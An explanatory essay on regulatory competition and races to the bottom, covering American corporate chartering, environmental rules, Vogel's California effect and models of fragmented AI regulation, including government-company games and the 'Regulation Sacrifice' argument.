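# Races to the Bottom in Fragmented Regulation: Vogel's Account of Regulatory Competition and AI Governance

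## Regulatory competition and the meaning of a race to the bottom

Regulatory competition occurs when governments change their rules in response to other governments' rules, to gain or keep business. A race to the bottom is regulatory competition that leaves rules laxer and worse than the citizens of the competing jurisdictions want. (A jurisdiction is a territory that can make its own rules, such as a US state, a country or the European Union.) The idea comes from American company law and is more than a century old. People now apply it to artificial intelligence because US states, national governments, the EU and international bodies all make AI rules separately, and each may avoid strict rules for fear that AI companies will take their business elsewhere. But the political scientist David Vogel argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade often spreads the strict rules of large, rich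 markets, and some legal scholars think that a race toward laxer rules can leave people better off.

### The race for company charters

A company in the United States can incorporate in any state, even one where it does no business. That state's law governs what the company's managers owe its shareholders. A company that prefers another state's law can switch by filing papers, without moving its offices or workers.

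For much of the nineteenth century the states granted charters sparingly. They capped how much capital a company could raise and how much it could borrow, let many charters lapse after 20 to 50 years, and generally barred companies from owning shares in other companies. New Jersey dropped this ban in the late 1880s, which made the holding company possible, and many of the large industrial combinations of the period took out charters there. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) describes how the state loosened its law and collected incorporation fees and franchise taxes in return. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Center for Audit Quality Gallery on Corporate Governance*, the income was so large that New Jersey needed no other revenue.

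New York tried to keep up by loosening its company law in 1890. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, explaining that the company would otherwise incorporate in New Jersey, and later that year the legislature gave companies more freedom to hold shares in one another. This did not stop the outflow. New Jersey chartered 1,336 companies in the first seven months of 1899 alone, with more than $2 billion of authorized capital between them. Delaware and Maine copied the New Jersey law and charged companies less. Arizona and South Dakota charged no annual tax, but they drew so many dubious companies that investors grew wary of any firm chartered in either state, and promoters went elsewhere.

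Much of this history comes from an opinion that Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1933, dissenting in part from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about a Florida tax on chain stores. One line became famous: "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity." Brandeis thought the leading industrial states still believed in their old restrictions but gave them up because any company could escape them by getting a charter in another state, and a state that held out would lose both the revenue and the control. Most later versions of the argument make the same central complaint, that competition leaves a state with a rule it would not have chosen on its own.

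New Jersey tried to withdraw from the competition in 1913, when it again forbade companies to hold shares in one another after Governor Woodrow Wilson had pressed for reform. It repealed the ban in 1917, after a state commission reported that companies were going to other states and that New Jersey was losing the revenue with no gain to the country. Delaware took the lead, a change usually attributed to Wilson's reforms, though Grandy connects it with changes in the structure of New Jersey's economy. *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect*, by Anne Anderson, Jill Brown and Parveen Gupta on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that more than 60 percent of Fortune 500 companies had Delaware charters by 2017. It uses "Delaware effect" for what a Delaware charter does to a company's value, but in debates about regulation the term means the loosening of rules as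 jurisdictions compete for mobile firms. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) recounts how scholars extended the idea from charters to factories and then to competition between countries. The evidence on whether Delaware's law has hurt or helped shareholders is mixed.

### Moving, threatening to move, and the fear of a move

Rules cost firms money, and a firm gains by moving whenever the saving exceeds the cost of the move. Governments want the taxes, fees and jobs that firms bring. Moving a charter costs almost nothing, so firms do it. In June 2026, Dell's shareholders voted, with 97 percent in favor, to move the computer maker's charter from Delaware to Texas, where it already had its headquarters. Revell (2026), in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*, described the Texas courts as friendlier to business. dpa-AFX's *ExxonMobil To Complete Redomiciliation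 To Texas On July 1* (2026) reported ExxonMobil's plan to leave New Jersey for Texas, and Eastmoney's *据美国证券交易委员会文件 埃克森美孚已于2026年7月1日完成迁址重组* (2026) reported that it completed the move on that date. Departures from Delaware have drawn press attention since early 2024, when a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, as Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) recounts. When a firm arranges its location or activities so that laxer rules apply, this is called regulatory arbitrage.

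Factories are much harder to move than charters. Vogel and Kagan reviewed the research on environmental rules and reported that the rules had little effect on where firms located.

But a firm may not need to move. General Electric got its special charter without leaving New York. Swire's (1996) law review article on environmental rules, *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, explains why such threats can work even on conscientious officials. A firm can estimate its profits fairly well, but officials have a much vaguer idea of what cleaner air is worth to their citizens, and they do not know how strict a rule the firm would accept. The errors that survive tend to favor the firm, because it walks away when officials ask too much and accepts when they ask too little.

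Regulatory chill occurs when a government does not adopt a rule it would otherwise want, for fear of losing business. This can happen without anyone making a threat. Early in the twentieth century, Northern US states were slow to restrict child labor because they feared that factories would move to the South, where it was still legal. The fear can have this effect even when it is mistaken. Swire points out that a firm that misjudges its market loses money, whereas officials can act for years on a false belief that laxity is their only option. They can also profess the belief without holding it, as a respectable excuse for doing industry a favor.

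This makes the evidence hard to interpret. A researcher can count the firms that moved, and perhaps find records of those that threatened to, but a chill is harder to observe because its effect is that a law is not passed. Vogel and Kagan, who are generally skeptical of the downward race, acknowledge a "political drag effect," in which pollution may fall while governments still hold back from the even stricter rules that their citizens would like. They add that it is difficult to say how much stricter those rules would have been.

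### Two questions inside one phrase

"Bottom" can mean less regulation or a bad result, and people often confuse the two. Swire encountered this confusion at a symposium where speakers discussed injury lawsuits. US states might compete by letting their juries award large sums to local people at the expense of companies from other states. Some participants described this as a race to the top, while others worried about a race to the bottom because the results would be unfair and inefficient. Both groups could have been right, since one could have meant the level of regulation and the other the quality of the result.

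Swire separated the question of whether competition makes rules laxer or stricter from the question of whether the result is better or worse. For the first, he proposed the neutral terms "race to laxity" and "race to strictness," where laxity means less government intervention. For the second, he used "desirability" and "undesirability," and deliberately left open what counts as desirable because people disagree about the goals of most laws.

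The dispute over company charters shows why it helps to separate the direction of a change in rules from its merits. In 1974 the law professor William Cary condemned what he called a "race for the bottom" and called for national minimum standards, because he thought states were pleasing managers at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, agreed that the rules had loosened. But he argued that investors would pay less for shares in a company under bad law, which gave managers a reason to pick good law. Richard Revesz, also a law professor, later defended competition between states over pollution rules on similar economic grounds.

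| Scholar | Subject | Direction of the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cary | Company charters | Laxer | Worse |
| Winter | Company charters | Laxer | Better |
| Revesz | Environment | Laxer | Better, if officials serve their citizens well and pollution stays in the state |
| Vogel | Environment and consumer safety | Often stricter | No general verdict, since a strict rule may be protectionism |
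| Swire | Environment | Usually laxer | Often worse |

Rules can also become both stricter and worse. Swire's example is the waste dump that a whole region needs and every town refuses. In a race to the bottom, rules end up both laxer and worse in the judgment of the people who live under them. A state that relaxes a pollution rule because its citizens would rather have the wages may be in a race to laxity, but it is not in a race to the bottom.

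### Fragmented authority, and the other AI race

Authority over AI is fragmented in two ways that call for different evidence. One is that many governments, from US states to China and the EU, have their own laws. Each can bind the people and firms in its territory, and a company can respond by choosing where to work and where to sell. New Jersey and New York were in this situation in the 1890s.

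Many international bodies also have overlapping mandates. The OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the Council of Europe and the United Nations have all produced principles or agreements on AI, and none has authority over the others. The typical worry here is forum shopping, which means choosing the body most likely to give the result one wants. This doesn't require relocating anything. A government that dislikes the terms in one body can put its effort into another, and a company can lobby whichever body it expects to be most receptive. We can learn rather little about this from findings on corporate charters and industrial pollution.

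People who talk about an "AI race" usually mean a different race from these two, in which AI developers compete to release better products sooner. A developer worried about a rival may cut its safety testing short. That competition would continue under a single world government with one rulebook, so long as the rulebook allowed it. Conversely, states competed over charters without any technological rush. The commercial and regulatory races do interact, since a government that sees its companies racing against foreign ones may hesitate to slow them down. But a government deciding whether to require a safety test faces different pressures from a company deciding whether to skip one, so a remedy for one race may not work on the other.

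### Products, processes, floors and ceilings

How far a government's rules reach depends a good deal on what they cover. A product standard is a rule about the thing sold, such as a limit on the exhaust from new cars. California can keep a car that breaks the limit off its market wherever the car was built. A process standard is a rule about how a thing is made, such as a limit on the smoke from car factories. California can enforce that limit at home, but to enforce it in Nevada it would have to inspect chimneys in another state. If Nevada let its factories pollute, US constitutional law would probably stop California from taxing or excluding their cars in retaliation. Swire estimated that most environmental law consists of process standards.

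The distinction between product and process standards matters to Vogel's argument, which is mainly about products. He coined the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from a large, rich market to the places that sell into it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later coined "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules into global practice through the pull of the EU market. AI rules do not fit neatly into either category. A rule about what a chatbot may tell a child looks like a product standard, while a rule about how a developer trains and tests its models before release looks more like a process standard. However, a government might still make compliance with the second kind of rule a condition of sale.

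A higher level of government can also step in through preemption, which means overriding or barring the rules of a lower one, as when a US state forbids its cities to ban plastic bags. It can set a floor, a minimum that lower governments may exceed, such as the US federal minimum wage, which many states exceed. Or it can set a ceiling, a maximum that they may not exceed, as some states do when they forbid their cities to set a higher minimum wage than the state's. A floor stops a race to laxity at a chosen level and leaves stricter governments alone. Because a ceiling blocks stricter rules, it also prevents any California effect those rules might have started. Much then depends on how strict and how broad a rule the higher government is willing to adopt.

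The rival views of AI regulation part on five questions:

1. What did earlier regulatory races actually do to standards?
2. Can AI developers escape a strict jurisdiction's rules by moving, or do the rules follow them to their customers?
3. Are AI rules in fact getting laxer or stricter?
4. Do the harms from lax AI rules stay inside the jurisdiction that adopts them? If they spill over, even a government that serves its own citizens perfectly may regulate too little.
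5. Would a single authority do better than many, given that it could also be the one to set the ceiling too low?

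## The case that divided authority drives standards down

On this view, even officials who know what their citizens want and honestly try to provide it can end up with weaker rules than any of them would have chosen alone. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse when they all make it than if none did.

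### Two states and the same factories

Swire takes his example from Revesz, who presented it as the traditional account and then rejected it. The example begins with a state on an island, unaffected by anything beyond its shores. Its firms pollute as much as is profitable and ignore the harm to people who breathe the air, so the state sets a limit. It chooses the level of strictness at which the benefits of cleaner air most exceed the costs of pollution control, say 7 on a scale of 10.

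Now suppose two identical states both start at 7, and factories can move between them. State Two loosens its rule to attract factories from State One, along with the wages and taxes they bring. State One then loosens its own rule to win the factories back. Both states end up at 4, with dirtier air but the same number of factories and the same wages and taxes as before.

The table below uses made-up numbers to show why neither state keeps its pollution rule at strictness 7. Each state starts with factories worth 10 points to its residents. The rule (cleaner air minus the cost of compliance) is worth 6 points at strictness 7 and 3 points at strictness 4. A state that sets a weaker rule than its neighbor takes half of the neighbor's factories, worth 5 points.

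| Illustrative payoffs (State One, State Two) | State Two at 7 | State Two at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| State One at 7 | 16, 16 | 11, 18 |
| State One at 4 | 18, 11 | 13, 13 |

If State Two stays at 7, State One gets 16 points by staying and 18 by undercutting. If State Two has already dropped to 4, State One gets 11 by staying and 13 by following. Choosing 4 is better by two points either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for State Two, so both choose 4 and get 13, although both would have got 16 by staying at 7. They could promise each other to stay at 7, but each would gain two points by breaking the promise.

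A federal floor at 7 removes the bottom row and the right-hand column. Going above 7 would make a state's rule less valuable and drive factories away, so both states stay at 7 and get 16. A state can therefore sensibly vote for a floor set at a standard it would otherwise undercut. The United States eventually dealt with child labor this way, through federal minimum standards that the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

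In this example, a state gains by undercutting because the factories it attracts are worth 5 points and the damage is worth 3. If a looser rule attracted factories worth only 2 points, both states would stay at 7 and there would be no dilemma. So a lot depends on how readily firms move, and the research that Vogel and Kagan reviewed found that environmental rules had little effect on where firms located. But undercutting is more tempting when pollution crosses a border. If two of the three points of damage drift into the neighboring state, the state that undercuts bears only 1 point, and factories worth 2 points are enough to start the race.

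Swire doubts that officials ever see payoffs this clearly, and he puts more weight on ordinary politics. The costs of a pollution rule come early, in dollars, and fall on firms that know who they are. The benefits come later and are spread over many people, some of whom will never know that cleaner air kept them from getting cancer. The firms therefore have more reason to organize, and their smaller number makes it easier. This would weaken rules even on the island. Competition strengthens the firms' threats because they can threaten to move to another state, whereas a firm on the island can only threaten to produce less. This version of the argument is more realistic than the table, but it makes divided authority only part of the cause.

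### Company law and clean air

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, made the best-known case of this kind in his 1974 attack on state company law. Managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the fees has an incentive to please them, even at the shareholders' expense. Most of a large company's shareholders live in other states, so most of their losses fall outside the state that sets the rules. Cary proposed a national minimum standard. Swire quotes a 1977 assessment that academic commentators "almost universally" thought state company law too lax in protecting shareholders. That agreement shows how persuasive the argument was, but it is not evidence that shareholders had lost money. Also in 1977, Winter published a reply arguing that investors would pay less for shares in badly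 governed companies.

Law professor Richard Stewart's 1977 article is the standard reference for the environment. Swire credits Stewart and others with several reasons for national rules. Pollution crosses state lines, a national agency can spread the cost of expertise, and national politics may favor the environment more than state politics does. Another reason is the race to the bottom, in which states lower their standards to attract factories or keep the ones they have.

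Stewart's *Pyramids of Sacrifice?* is largely about what happens after a central government sets a floor, or national minimum standard. In 1970 Congress required the whole country to meet uniform air quality standards by 1977. As that deadline arrived, 146 of the 247 air quality regions violated the standard for particulates, such as soot and dust. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had about 2,150 people and $60 million to enforce its air and water programs, while the country had some 200,000 stationary sources of air pollution and more than 125 million motor vehicles. The agency had to rely on state agencies, which were short of money and qualified staff and faced pressure from politicians, industry, unions and citizens who worried about jobs and development. A rule can therefore be weaker in practice than in law, and a central government that sets a floor without the means to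 enforce it has not really ended the race to the bottom.

Stewart's main example supports the theory less well, however. Some cities could meet the air standards only by restricting driving, and the agency estimated that San Francisco would have had to cut its annual mileage by 97 percent. Many states refused to adopt such controls. When the agency tried to make states carry out its own plans, three of the four federal appeals courts that heard the cases denied it some or all of the power to do so. But the opposition came from commuters, downtown merchants and developers, and Stewart thought that most San Franciscans would rather keep their cars than get rid of the smog. If he was right, local officials were doing what their citizens wanted. The air was still bad for the young, the old and the sick, which may well justify a national rule but doesn't make the episode a race to the bottom.

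### Rules that never get written

The same dilemma arises if both states start at 4 instead of 7, having never had a strict rule. The first to move up to 7 would fall from 13 points to 11, so neither moves. Regulatory chill then leaves both states with a weaker rule than they would choose together, even though no government has repealed anything and no firm has relocated or threatened to.

Regulatory chill can also occur while standards rise. This is the "political drag" that Vogel and Kagan acknowledge, citing the legal scholars Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin. A country might raise its standards from 3 to 5 in strictness over twenty years when its citizens would have preferred 7. Its air would still be getting cleaner. Critics of the race-to-the-bottom argument often point to falling pollution, which is good evidence against a collapse of standards but does little to refute the drag argument.

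Gareth Porter, writing in 1999, thought that competition held standards down most in industrializing countries. According to Vogel and Kagan, he accepted that there was no evidence that foreign competition had led any OECD country to settle for environmental standards that were too weak. He was concerned about countries that compete with other fairly poor countries and hesitate to enforce the environmental rules they already have. These countries are "stuck at the bottom," as he put it, and keep one another there without pulling rich countries down. The logic resembles that of the two states that start at 4. Vogel and Kagan object that he gave no systematic evidence for his argument.

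Evidence of chill is hard to get because nobody can observe what a government would have done if it had not feared losing business. Opinion polls are a poor substitute, because people who say they want cleaner air may not want it at the price. A weak rule can also have other causes, such as a tight budget or an effective lobby at home. The political scientist Miles Kahler, whom Vogel and Kagan discuss, reasoned that countries in a race should end up with similar rules, so he suggested looking for convergence. He found little of it, even in taxation. He argued that if a race had finished, tax havens would no longer exist, because every country's taxes would be as low as theirs.

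Kahler's test works better for a completed race than for regulatory chill. Three countries might have rules at strictness levels of 3, 5 and 7 because competition keeps them from adopting the 4, 6 and 8 their citizens would prefer, yet their rules would not have converged at all. The test can also err in the other direction, since governments may adopt similar rules after copying a good idea or signing a treaty.

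Regulatory chill, in which governments hold back rules for fear of losing out to competitors, might be a large effect, but nobody can measure it. Neither those who believe in it nor those who doubt it can therefore assume they are right about its size. The strongest evidence would be cases in which a government shelves a rule, cites its competitors as the reason, and then adopts the rule once those competitors have to follow it too.

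### Which firms can start a downward race

Some industries give governments more reason for fear than others. Debora Spar and David Yoffie, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarize, expect multinational firms to drag rules down when four conditions hold together:

- Products, or the main inputs, are much the same wherever they come from. Buyers then choose mostly on price, and a small saving on compliance can win a sale.
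- Differences between countries are large, so there is something to gain by moving.
- Sunk costs are low, which means that a firm abandons little of value when it leaves.
- Transaction costs are low, so arranging the move and doing business from the new place is cheap.

Company charters, which a company can switch by filing papers, satisfy these conditions about as well as anything could. A steel mill doesn't meet the condition on sunk costs, because its owner can't move the furnaces. Spar and Yoffie think all four conditions rarely hold at once, so firms in most international industries cannot move from country to country in search of lax rules. They also think common standards can halt a race that has already begun, whether governments agree on those standards or an industry adopts them itself.

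This is a useful check on the simple dilemma, which assumes that factories will move. But it concerns relocation, and a firm that sells software can also ignore a rule while operating from abroad, or keep its product out of the country.

### The AI version: comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold put those responses at the center of their model of AI regulation. They treat it as a game between governments and companies, first inside one jurisdiction and then among many. The local game has four steps:

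1. The government decides whether to regulate AI, given the harms it sees to its citizens.
2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply with the rules or evade them.
3. If companies evade, the regulator either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Stepping up might mean applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. A company may decide to leave the market altogether.

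A jurisdiction may therefore end up with no AI regulation. If it does regulate, companies may comply, respond with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdraw. Google and Meta, for example, pulled out of China because they would not comply with its censorship laws.

A company will leave a country if complying with its rules costs more than the market is worth to the company, so a small country has more reason than a large one to fear strict enforcement. A regulator that fears an exit, or that lacks the technical staff to detect violations, may tolerate evasion, and companies that expect this tolerance will evade. A government that foresees this may decide not to pass the law, which creates a regulatory chill even though no company has moved or broken a rule. Lancieri and colleagues list the cost of enforcement among the reasons for a government not to regulate, along with regulatory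 capture, in which rules serve the industry instead of the public, and a belief that the harms are small.

Once many jurisdictions play at the same time, the model has four possible global outcomes.

| Global outcome | What happens | Example from Lancieri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries make their own AI rules and put up with some evasion, and companies still operate across borders | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the US |
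| International harmonization | Governments align their rules, often with support from companies that want lower compliance costs | Merger review, where national rules grew more alike |
| Unilateral imposition | One powerful jurisdiction regulates early and strictly, and companies adopt its standard worldwide | Apple's global switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules at any cost, and companies build separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

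Downward pressure on standards comes from companies that play governments off against one another. They can do this under almost any of these four outcomes, none of which is itself a race to the bottom. Lancieri and colleagues say that tech companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and that the French AI developer Mistral has partly succeeded in pushing EU rules toward its own interests. In the Irish case, the EU had a common rule, but the weakness was in who enforced it. Stewart had described much the same problem in American air pollution law.

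*AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes a trade-off for governments between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. A country that leaves its market open to foreign AI services may let companies avoid its rules. If it closes these gaps, companies may have to build a separate product for it, and its citizens may get new tools late or not at all. Groups of like-minded countries could ease the problem by agreeing on common rules, but Lancieri expects high stakes and conflicting interests to push governments toward isolation instead.

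Lancieri and colleagues think the most likely outcome is "strategic fragmentation," in which countries guard their independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where the benefits are clear. They read the Trump administration's January 2025 executive order on AI as a step in that direction. The four steps alone cannot establish this, because the outcome depends on how large the various costs are, and the forecast is a judgment about current politics. Lancieri and colleagues most fear harmonization on the companies' terms. Uniformity would not protect standards in that case, because a single lax rule would replace many different ones.

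### Loosening rules for fear of a rival

The states in the dilemma want factories. National governments that make AI rules also want to stay ahead of other countries, which can weaken their rules even when no company threatens to leave. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice." Its premise is that moving a month faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and deal with the problems later.

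Abiri cites several examples of this argument. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri sees a narrower version of the argument in China, though he concedes that the evidence is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. The same fear makes both countries wary of treaties that might restrain them more than their rival. Abiri reads the declaration that governments issued at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit as binding them only to meet again.

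This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the fear is justified. If safety rules do make a country lose the race, and losing is worse than having lax rules, then loosening them is the dominant choice and only a binding agreement can help. Abiri thinks the fear is mistaken. If he is right, a country that loosens its rules hurts itself whatever its rivals do, and it could stop without waiting for a treaty. He argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

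Abiri's evidence that leads do not last is the strongest part of the case. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. The American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri also cites MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This is weaker evidence, because a test that both models nearly ace will show a small gap even if their abilities differ. Abiri concludes that a lead in AI lasts for months, not decades. However, comparisons of public models miss anything the leading companies have not released.

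Abiri acknowledges that a short lead may still be valuable. If a year of superiority were enough to achieve something decisive, the sacrifice might be rational. Evidence that leads last only months also creates a tension in his case, because a small delay matters more to who is ahead when the race is close. This makes it more important for him to show that rules cause very little delay.

Abiri's evidence on this point is mixed. He reports that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. He uses this to show that China does regulate AI, which is a fair answer to the claim that American companies face an unregulated rival. But if leads last only months, as he argues, a six-month delay is a serious setback. Approvals did get faster. Eleven companies had cleared China's process within a month of the rules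 taking effect in August 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

Most of Abiri's other examples come from outside AI regulation. IBM reported that data-provenance standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but it was describing its own governance program. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision in a "sandbox," and those firms reached the market 40 percent faster than firms using the standard approval process. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992. These comparisons show that a good approval process is faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than having none, which is the comparison that matters to a government tempted by the Regulation Sacrifice. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional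 investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but it was about digital assets. He is more convincing when he cites Bradford's argument that Europe lags in technology mostly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy, and much less because of its digital rules. He also accepts that bad regulation can be very expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. He therefore has good reason to reject the claim that all safety rules are ruinous, but he has not shown that any particular AI rule would be cheap.

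Abiri argues that deregulation removes tools a country needs to protect itself. Labels that record where a video came from make fakes easier to detect, and screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for someone with an AI model's help to build a pathogen. If capabilities spread within months, a country that skips such measures gains a brief advantage but remains exposed. That seems right for measures like DNA screening, which protect a country whoever built the model. But when a government requires tests only of its own developers, a foreign model that skipped them can still do harm across the border. Even a government that doesn't hold the mistaken belief can therefore need its rivals to require such tests too.

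## Vogel's case that trade can drive standards up

The two states in the prisoner's dilemma weaken their rules because factories can leave. But a firm can't escape a rule on its product by moving if it still wants to sell in the strict state, because officials there can block the product wherever it was made. The firm has to comply, and once it has paid to do so, it may want its competitors to face the same rule. Vogel based *Trading Up* on this reasoning.

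Vogel was answering people who thought freer trade was bad for consumers and the environment. Vogel and Kagan list environmentalists, trade unions and consumer groups among them, and quote the economist Herman Daly, who wrote in 1993 that "unrestricted trade imposes lower standards." Vogel replied that liberal trade policies often raise standards, but he didn't claim they always do. Mitchell, reviewing *Trading Up*, describes the California and Delaware effects as pulling in opposite directions, so one cannot tell from theory alone which will prevail. Vogel also wrote in the magazine *The American Prospect* that the world trade regime "neither encourages nor inhibits" countries that want to balance market goals with social ones, which is a much more modest claim than the phrase "race to the top" suggests.

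### Liqueur, bottles and tuna

The book begins with European food and environmental law, then covers the GATT (the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade), food safety, American law and trade within North America. Many of its cases are disputes in which one country said a rule protected consumers or nature and another called it protectionist.

Mitchell retells a European example. By the 1960s the countries of what is now the EU had removed most tariffs on one another's goods, and they tried to agree on common standards for food. This proved unworkable even for bread. Meanwhile Germany kept out Cassis de Dijon, a French liqueur, because it contained too little alcohol, arguing that weak liqueurs might get people into the habit of drinking too much. In 1979 the European Court struck down the ban. It held that Germany had to prove both that its rule protected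 the public and that no less restrictive rule would do so. Germany could regulate production on its own soil, the court held, but had to admit goods that another member country had lawfully produced, a principle known as mutual recognition.

Mutual recognition works against the California effect. A strict country that must admit goods made under its neighbors' looser rules loses the leverage of excluding them, and its own producers, who must still follow the strict rule, have a reason to ask for a looser one. The country can keep that leverage only if it proves that its rule protects people.

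*Trading Up* (1995) also covers the Danish bottle case, in which such a defense partly succeeded. Denmark required sellers of beer and soft drinks to take back their containers. In 1988 the European Court upheld this requirement but struck down a limit on how much importers could sell in containers Denmark had not approved. The United States did worse in the tuna-dolphin dispute, another of the book's cases. It had barred Mexican tuna because of how many dolphins the fishing fleet killed, and in 1991 a GATT panel sided with Mexico. The American rule concerned how the fleet caught the fish, which was otherwise no different from other tuna.

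Vogel's choice of cases affected what he could find. As Vogel and Kagan acknowledge, his book dealt mainly with the safety and environmental impact of traded products. A country's limits on its own smokestack emissions rarely keep foreign goods out, so they rarely cause trade disputes.

### California's cars

Vogel's leading example comes from inside the United States. Los Angeles had severe smog in the 1950s and 1960s, and California passed clean air laws before the federal government did. The 1970 Clean Air Act let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones if it got a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Other states may follow the federal rules or California's but may not write their own, so a carmaker never needs more than two versions of a car for the whole country. *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026), which openly takes California's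 side, counts more than 100 waivers over five decades.

In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and let California set stricter ones. Swire recounts that in 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced that they would comply with California's new limits, and that the courts upheld New York's adoption of them. By Dow's count, 16 states have adopted at least some of California's rules.

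This is the reverse of what happened with company charters, where New Jersey's loose law led New York to loosen its own. It is harder to say how much of the change came from trade. Congress and the eastern states still had to choose the stricter limits, and many eastern cities had their own smog. California's market probably made the choice easier, because carmakers were already building compliant cars by then.

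California still needs a federal waiver to go beyond the national rules, and since 2025 the federal government has been trying to take that permission away. That year Congress rescinded California's authority to phase out new gas-powered cars by 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief. California's lawsuit over the decision is still pending. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, for cars, trucks and lawn and garden equipment, to repeal under the Congressional Review Act. The Act lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most laws need. If Congress repealed these waivers too, carmakers would face no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from tailpipes, according to *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026). A later president could not easily restore California's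 powers.

California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation, and on September 2 federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the EPA's move. Howell said the agency had urged the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*). The Senate did not hold the votes it had planned for September and has effectively run out of time under its own rules. On November 4, Senate majority leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

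A California effect inside a federation can therefore last only as long as the federal government allows it. The carmakers' lobbying is a bigger problem for Vogel's argument. These companies had complied with California's rules for decades, and a simple version of his argument implies that they would want the rest of the country to adopt them.

### How selling abroad changes what a firm wants

Suppose a Japanese carmaker exports to the United States and has to meet an American exhaust limit. Complying costs money, but so does making one engine for export and another for sale at home. If Japan adopts the American limit, the carmaker can build a single engine in larger numbers, and any Japanese competitor that doesn't export has to catch up. Consumer and environmental groups in Japan can also ask why foreigners are getting the cleaner car. The carmaker would normally fight these groups, but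 now it has less reason to and may join them.

Firms can also support a strict rule because it hurts their rivals. Political scientists and economists call alliances between these firms and groups that want the same rule for other reasons "Baptists and bootleggers," a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. In the American South, Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers wanted the same laws because they closed legal sellers for a day. In Vogel's cases, the Baptists are usually environmentalists or consumer groups, and the bootleggers are firms that can meet a rule more cheaply than foreign competitors. Domestic firms often have this advantage because they can help write the rule to suit the products they already make. Vogel and Kagan add that such alliances would be less common without international trade, because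 firms would have no foreign competitors to put at a disadvantage.

The alliance seems to need both campaigners and an industry that stands to gain. American anti-smoking campaigners had little success in discouraging cigarette exports, and Vogel thought an important reason was that no American industry would benefit. "There were baptists but no bootleggers," he says, as quoted in *Of green and greenbacks*, Down To Earth's review of the book.

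Strict rules can also spread because one place has shown that companies can meet them. Before a rule takes effect, companies can say that it is impossible to meet or ruinously expensive, and officials often can't tell whether this is true. Once companies are selling cars that comply in California, they can't convincingly say this in New York. Vogel put less emphasis on this demonstration effect than Swire did, but it may have the widest reach because it doesn't require trade. A German power station that runs profitably with lower emissions is evidence for officials even in a country that buys nothing from Germany.

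### One version or two

Whether an exporter favors the strict rule depends largely on whether it is cheaper to make one version of its product or two. Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 appliances a year, 400,000 in a strict market and 600,000 at home, where the rules are looser. To stay in the strict market, it must make those 400,000 comply. It can build the other 600,000 to the strict standard too, or spend $40 million a year to maintain a second version for the home market, with its own design, production line and stock.

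If compliance costs $50 per unit, upgrading the home units costs 600,000 × $50 = $30 million. This is less than $40 million, so the company makes one version. At $100 per unit the upgrade costs $60 million, and two versions are cheaper. The choice switches at about $67. More generally, one version is cheaper when

*c* × (*N* − *S*) < *F*

where *c* is the extra cost per unit, *N* is the number of units the company sells everywhere, *S* is the number it sells in the strict market, and *F* is the cost of maintaining a second version. A larger strict market leaves fewer units to upgrade, so it can tip the decision even when compliance is expensive, as in the last row below.

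| Extra cost per unit | Units sold in the strict market | Cost of upgrading the rest | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 400,000 | $30 million | $40 million | One version |
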